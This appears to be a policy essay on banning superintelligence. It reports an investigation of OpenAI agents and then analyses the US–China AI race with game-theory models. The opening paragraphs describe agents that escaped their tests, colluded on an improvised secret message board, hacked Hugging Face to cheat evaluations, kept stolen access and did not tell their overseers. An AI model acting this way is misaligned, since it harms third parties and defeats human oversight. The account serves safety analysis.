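The best public evidence of how well developers control their current systems comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their tests and hacked Hugging Face over several days. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

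SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated on a secret message board they had improvised on a shared server, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. They were cheating to get high scores. Many recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it, so they should continue. Another wouldn't delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using its stolen access. A handful considered telling OpenAI, but none did.

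These agents were far from superintelligent, and there is no sign that they wanted power for its own sake. But they conspired and broke into other people's computers in pursuit of an apparently harmless goal, a high score, which is roughly what theorists of loss of control had predicted. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers don't think better security alone will solve the problem. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

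### Would China be worse at keeping control?

According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks Chinese projects will take risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Chinese developers do publish less about safety. Anthropic says that only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

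CAISI measured how readily DeepSeek obeys malicious users, which is a different problem from a model escaping its developer's control. The worst known escape happened at an American company, though that may be partly because American models are more capable and American companies disclose more. American developers probably have a better chance of controlling superintelligence, since they do more research on the problem, but nobody in either country has shown that their methods would work on a system much smarter than its developers.

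A drawback of a Western ban is that Chinese companies would be the first to face the hardest control problems, and they have less experience with such problems than Western companies do. But they would also have less reason to hurry, because they would have no Western competitor to beat. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could use a two-year lead to slow down and make its AI safe, whereas a two-month lead would leave no time. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control, so it might not use the time that way.

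### Life under a Chinese superintelligence

If China did keep control, the political danger would be serious. Dictators have always needed police officers and soldiers to carry out their orders, who sometimes refuse. Anthropic expects AI to make repression possible without them, and cites the cameras, biometric records and monitoring of communications that China already uses in Xinjiang. Aschenbrenner fears that robot police and nearly perfect lie detectors would end the risk of coups and uprisings, so that a dictatorship could last indefinitely. He wants societies to be able to discover and correct their mistakes, which any permanent dictatorship would prevent. This argument doesn't depend on Western values being better.

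If China built superintelligence first and nuclear deterrence still worked, people in democracies would be more likely to face pressure from outside than to live under Chinese police. That pressure could include hacked infrastructure, dependence on Chinese technology, and threats over Taiwan or trade that their governments would find harder to resist. If deterrence failed, China could demand almost anything.

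An American superintelligence could also end democracy. Rendall and colleagues warn that a monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. Fearon cites research on how a president, general or company chief could seize power with an AI workforce loyal only to him. Elections and courts should make this less likely in America than in China, where one party already holds power. However, these safeguards depend partly on officials and soldiers refusing illegal orders, and AI could replace those people. The West still has good reason to prefer an American superintelligence to a Chinese one, but the risk of dictatorship in America weakens the case.

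Alexander goes further and doubts that it would matter much who controlled superintelligence. He argues that there would be enough wealth for everyone, and that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no reason to put people in camps. He admits that this requires a ruler with at least some decency. That would risk a lot on the character of that ruler and every successor.

### Defending a country with narrower AI

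A country that banned superintelligence could still use AI for its defence. Today's models are already very useful in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, with help from Claude Mythos Preview.

Such a model would offer only partial protection against superintelligence. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that hackers could exploit. The defender's AI finds 900 of them, and engineers fix those. A superintelligent attacker could have found the same 900 and 90 more. The fixes leave it with 90 ways in instead of 990, but it may need only one.

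The defender has some advantages, though. It can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, while the attacker often has to work without seeing the code. It can keep backups and disconnect its most important systems, as Fearon recommends for nuclear command. Hackers would still steal secrets and cause expensive disruption, but a power grid that engineers could restart by hand within a day would be a poor target for blackmail. Fearon also notes that no army can be sure its own systems are free of intruders, which makes a complicated attack riskier. A superintelligent attacker would lose that reason for caution if it could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling its enemy's systems.

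A country with narrower AI would therefore not be helpless, and for the first few years of a ban it might be hardly weaker than China. Its position would get worse if China built superintelligence and kept control of it. It would also depend heavily on whether the ban let Western defenders keep improving general-purpose models like Mythos Preview. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would probably prevent that.

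## When a ban is in a country's own interest

Whether the United States would benefit from stopping depends partly on what China does, and vice versa. We can use game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, to work out each side's best choice once we know how each side ranks the possible outcomes. An outcome is stable if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

### Three games

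The tables below rank four outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst). The first number in each cell is the American ranking and the second is the Chinese one.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would rather stop together than race together, but each likes racing alone even better:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China stops, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by racing and 2 by stopping. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. The United States therefore races in either case, and so does China, although both would prefer to stop together.

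In a trust game, which economists also call a stag hunt, each country likes stopping together best:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, if both countries stop or both race, neither gains by switching alone, so each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the payoffs measure how much each outcome is worth and not just its rank, the United States should stop when it thinks China is more than 50% likely to stop too. If stopping together were worth 10 instead of 3, that threshold would fall to 11%. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue on these grounds that countries could keep an agreement even with imperfect verification.

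In the third game, the leader fears a catastrophe so much that it would stop whatever its rival did, while the follower sees a chance to overtake it:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| US races | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The only stable outcome is that the United States stops and China races.

Opponents of a ban usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, at least on China's side. Sanders assumes something like a trust game when he compares a deal with Xi to Reagan's deals with Gorbachev. The columnist Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express, places Amodei's September essay in the third game, because Amodei asks the leader to slow down while assuming that the follower won't. Supporters of a unilateral ban must also assume the third game to defend it as self-interest even when China races on, because in the other two games a country's worst outcome is to stop alone.

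### Earlier models of the race

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the model that most later ones build on. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team chooses how much safety to apply, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (a rival's victory is as good as its own) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster).

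When two teams know each other's capability, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to 40%. The teams cut corners because they fear losing, even though both would be safer if neither did.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could overpower any army, as those racing to build it assume, then losing control of it would threaten the country that built it, and a rival might attack before the project was finished. They therefore expect well-informed governments to be in a trust game, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the others do.

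But they also describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10% risk of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they should build it. If they consider Chinese dominance half as bad, and expect China to keep control, the two choices are equally bad. Much of the disagreement about a ban is over this comparison, which game theory can't settle.

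*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Fear of losing doesn't change the threshold, because that fear only matters when the rival races.

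#### A model in which racing is rational

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, are more favourable to the racers. Each country develops AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated, riskier one. The first to succeed gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerated. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x* of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

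(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which is worth 2. Both countries accelerate if the shared cost is 1, but they are in a trust game if it is 3.

In this model, a country never gains by holding back alone. Once China accelerates, the United States bears the full cost *c* whatever it does, so holding back only lowers its chance of winning. The same is true in the LessWrong post, because one builder creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

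They also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Countries can then cooperate more easily if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, is more pessimistic. In his simplest game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make matters worse, but he finds that growing existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

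### The Roussel model

Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat and let each country choose only between pausing and racing. Their model has four parameters:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in things like compute and research. It is 0 if the countries are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
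- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is measured against a safe victory, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is high when nobody can be sure what it takes to build superintelligence, so even a large lead may not decide the race.

A safe defeat is worth 1 − *W* and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If *W* is 1 and *C* is 4, a safe defeat is worth 0, and catastrophe is four times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

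If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)).

Each country has a safety level *s*, the probability that its superintelligence stays under control if that country wins the race. *s* is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for a country that races, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins. Racing against a pausing rival also makes a country faster by *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

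From these assumptions Roussel and colleagues derive how large *C* must be before each country prefers to pause. The last two columns give the results for Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, where *P* is 73%:

| Who pauses, and when | Minimum *C* | *W* = 1 | *W* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1 | 2.79 | 1.65 |
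| Leader, if the follower races | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (*e*^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | 4.31 | 2.71 |
| Follower, if the leader races | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (*e*^*B* − 1) × *P* − 1 | 13.42 | 9.10 |

The leader joins a mutual pause readily because the pause preserves its 73% chance of winning. The follower gives up more by joining, since it could raise its chance from 27% to 62% by racing while the leader pauses.

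#### The four regions

The thresholds divide the possible situations into four regions. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race. In Trust, both can stop or both can race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Here is one point in each region, with σ at 0.1 throughout:

| Region when *W* = 1 | Δ | *C* | Region when *W* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
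| Preemption | 0.1 | 2 | Trust |
| Trust | 0.1 | 3.5 | Safe Harmony |
| Subversion | 0.2 | 2.5 | Safe Harmony |
| Safe Harmony | 0.1 | 5 | Safe Harmony |

At the first point, when *W* is 1, a *C* of 2 is too low to make the follower pause, because its threshold is 2.79. When *W* falls to 0.7, that threshold drops to 1.65, so a mutual pause becomes stable. The leader would still race if the follower did, because its own threshold is 2.71. At the Subversion point, the leader pauses alone once *C* reaches 1.35, while the follower doesn't pause until *C* reaches 3.56. With the lower *W*, the follower also pauses once *C* reaches 2.19.

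Uncertainty matters even more. If σ doubles to 0.2 at the first point and *W* stays at 1, the follower joins a pause once *C* reaches 1.19, and the leader pauses alone once it reaches 1.39. Both countries would then pause at a *C* of 2, because neither could be confident of winning the race.

At the Trust point, widening the gap, Δ, from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the leader willing to pause alone, but it also raises the follower's threshold just above 3.5. The result is Subversion, and the mutual pause is no longer stable. This counts against Amodei's hope that a wider American lead would make China more willing to negotiate. In the model, a country that has fallen far behind would almost certainly lose under a mutual pause, so it has less reason to accept one. It pauses regardless of the gap only if *C* exceeds about 4.2.

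Experimental evidence gives some support to the idea that followers take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponents had just done. But they were individuals playing a simplified game, whereas a government has advisers and far more to lose.

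### What a country gains by stopping alone

If China keeps racing, an American ban can remove only the risk that American racing adds, so the ban's value depends on how much that would reduce the total risk.

In the Roussel model with Δ at 0.1, the total risk is 15% when both countries race, because the winner is always a country that raced. If the United States pauses alone, its chance of winning falls from 73% to 38%. But a catastrophe can then happen only if China wins, so the total risk falls to 62% of 15%, or 9.3%. With *W* at 1, racing is worth 0.62 − 0.15*C* to the United States and pausing is worth 0.38 − 0.093*C*, so pausing is better when *C* exceeds 4.3.

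That calculation assumes that the pausing country still has a 38% chance of building superintelligence first, and of doing so safely, which no real ban would allow. Roussel and colleagues call this a moratorium, but it is closer to pacing, a slower and more careful race. Under a lasting ban, the United States would have no chance of winning, and China would eventually win. The total risk would still be 15%, so the United States would have given up its chance of winning without reducing the risk.

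A unilateral ban can still benefit the country that adopts it if a second superintelligence would add to the danger. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one country wins. But if both countries would build superintelligence without a ban, and each system has an independent 15% risk of causing a catastrophe, an American ban cuts the total risk from about 28% to 15%.

In general, stopping pays when

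(fall in total risk) × (1 − *W* + *C*) > (chance of a safe victory given up) × *W*.

The next table applies this rule, assuming that the United States would otherwise be first 73% of the time:

| If the West bans superintelligence and China builds it | Risk if both race | Risk after the ban | *C* needed, *W* = 1 | *C* needed, *W* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first system is ever dangerous | 15% | 15% | Never pays | Never pays |
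| Each system is dangerous, and China's risk stays the same | 28% | 15% | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Each is dangerous, and China takes more care without a rival | 28% | 10% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Each is dangerous, and China's risk doubles | 28% | 30% | Never pays | Never pays |

The figures are only illustrative, but the differences between the rows are large. A unilateral ban can be in the West's interest even if China goes ahead, if catastrophe is several times worse than defeat and Chinese developers are not much more reckless alone than in a race. If the first superintelligence would prevent all later ones, a ban is in the West's interest only if it makes China's project safer.

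#### A pause that ends in time

A leader can gain much more from a temporary halt, because it may still win afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose products become dangerous when they get too far ahead of safety research. They find that racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, that the firms may either race or hold back when it is moderate, and that holding back is the only equilibrium when it is high. The leading firm advances to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then waits until safety research or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

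*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how a national pause would change the probability of a global catastrophe. In its main example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. The probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and keeps doing safety research, and 27% if both pause. By this estimate, the leader can get almost all the benefit of a 12-month mutual pause by pausing alone, without China's cooperation.

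However, the follower overtakes the leader if the pause lasts any longer. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project. With a two-year mutual pause, the risk is 7% if this holds and 79% if both countries finish their projects. The starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements.

Slowing down in the wrong way can increase the danger. Gan tests a rule that makes researchers use older models to develop new ones, much like Amodei's proposed waiting period. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own project from 75% to 68%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 87%. The leader loses time late in the race, when AI is most capable, so the follower catches up and has a dangerous system of its own.

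A mutual pause has a time limit too. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can catch up and the less time the other side has to respond. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends the limit to almost 32 months.

### How far to trust the Roussel model

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Anyone can check the algebra, so any bias would more likely affect the assumptions and the choice of evidence.

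The 15% risk is the authors' judgement, based on surveys of experts. They note that median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%, but their figure also includes other disasters, such as a permanent loss of control. If the risk is 5% instead, with Δ at 0.1 and *W* at 1, the *C* the follower needs to join a pause rises from 2.79 to 4.75, while the *C* at which the leader pauses alone falls from 4.31 to 2.31. The smaller danger makes the leader more willing to stop alone because the same number determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains. Nobody has shown that risk and speed are linked in this way.

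Each country is also a single decision-maker in the model. In reality, American companies lobby against restrictions, presidents think about the next election, and Chinese provinces compete for investment. A ban could benefit a country as a whole and still fail because the people who would lose from it have more influence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

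Governments can do more than pause or race. They can slow down, pause for a year, or stop and start again if the rival cheats. A country that can change course takes less risk by stopping first than it would in the one-off game, as long as it can see what its rival is doing and restart in time.

The most misleading assumption may be that both countries know *C* and agree on it. Suppose American leaders put *C* at 5 and Chinese leaders put it at 2, with Δ at 0.1 and *W* at 1. The United States then pauses and China races, although both would pause if they agreed on 5. If the estimates are swapped, the countries are in a trust game. So the West is in the worst position to stop alone when it is much more frightened than China, even if its fear is justified.

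Even when both sides see the danger, they may doubt each other's judgement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that know how dangerous their race is, but each is unsure whether the other is rational. They race until disaster strikes if trust is low, while two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high.

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of *C* are rising. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the safety institutes that several governments founded. Almost all of this evidence is Western, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. China's view matters more for a mutual pause, because the follower is harder to convince in the model.

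### Where the two governments stood in late 2026

Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a *W* of 1, as Sinha points out. So does Bessent's remark that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. In September, Trump also dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax", which implies a low *C*. Together these statements put the United States in Preemption.

By November Trump was less dismissive. When he said that superintelligence "may be too super" and announced joint guardrails with Xi, he at least allowed that it could be dangerous to the country that built it. That suggests a higher *C*, but one remark is weak evidence that he would give up the chance of winning.

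We can't tell from Bessent's prediction that China won't pause whether he thinks he is in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, because racing is the best response to a racing rival in both. We would learn more from knowing whether Washington would stop if it were sure that China had. With Δ at 0.1 and *W* at 1, a leader would stop even at a *C* of just 0.39. If American leaders still refused, they would have to consider catastrophe hardly worse than defeat, or have reasons the model leaves out, such as the economic cost.

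Chinese statements are harder to classify. *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival and Xi's concern about loss of control suggest that China's *C* is well above zero. Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips suggests it doesn't think the first country to build superintelligence will win everything, or at least not soon. A low *W* and a high *C* would put China in Trust or Safe Harmony. But a government that hoped to overtake a rival that had stopped would also call for cooperation, so China's speeches fit Subversion as well.

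A few developments would be better evidence than speeches. Limits on automated research inside Chinese companies would suggest a high *C*, because Beijing would be accepting slower progress to reduce the danger. A secret crash programme would suggest a low *C*. A serious accident at a Chinese laboratory could raise *C* in Beijing more than any Western warning. If a country led by a wide margin for a year without gaining much military or economic power, both governments would have reason to lower their estimates of *W*.

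The most direct test of which game the two countries are in would be an American offer to stop developing superintelligence if China also stopped and let inspectors check. China would refuse or try to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust game it would accept if it believed the United States would comply. A refusal would be ambiguous, because China might refuse out of distrust. The United States would still learn more from making the offer than from guessing, and it wouldn't have to stop first.
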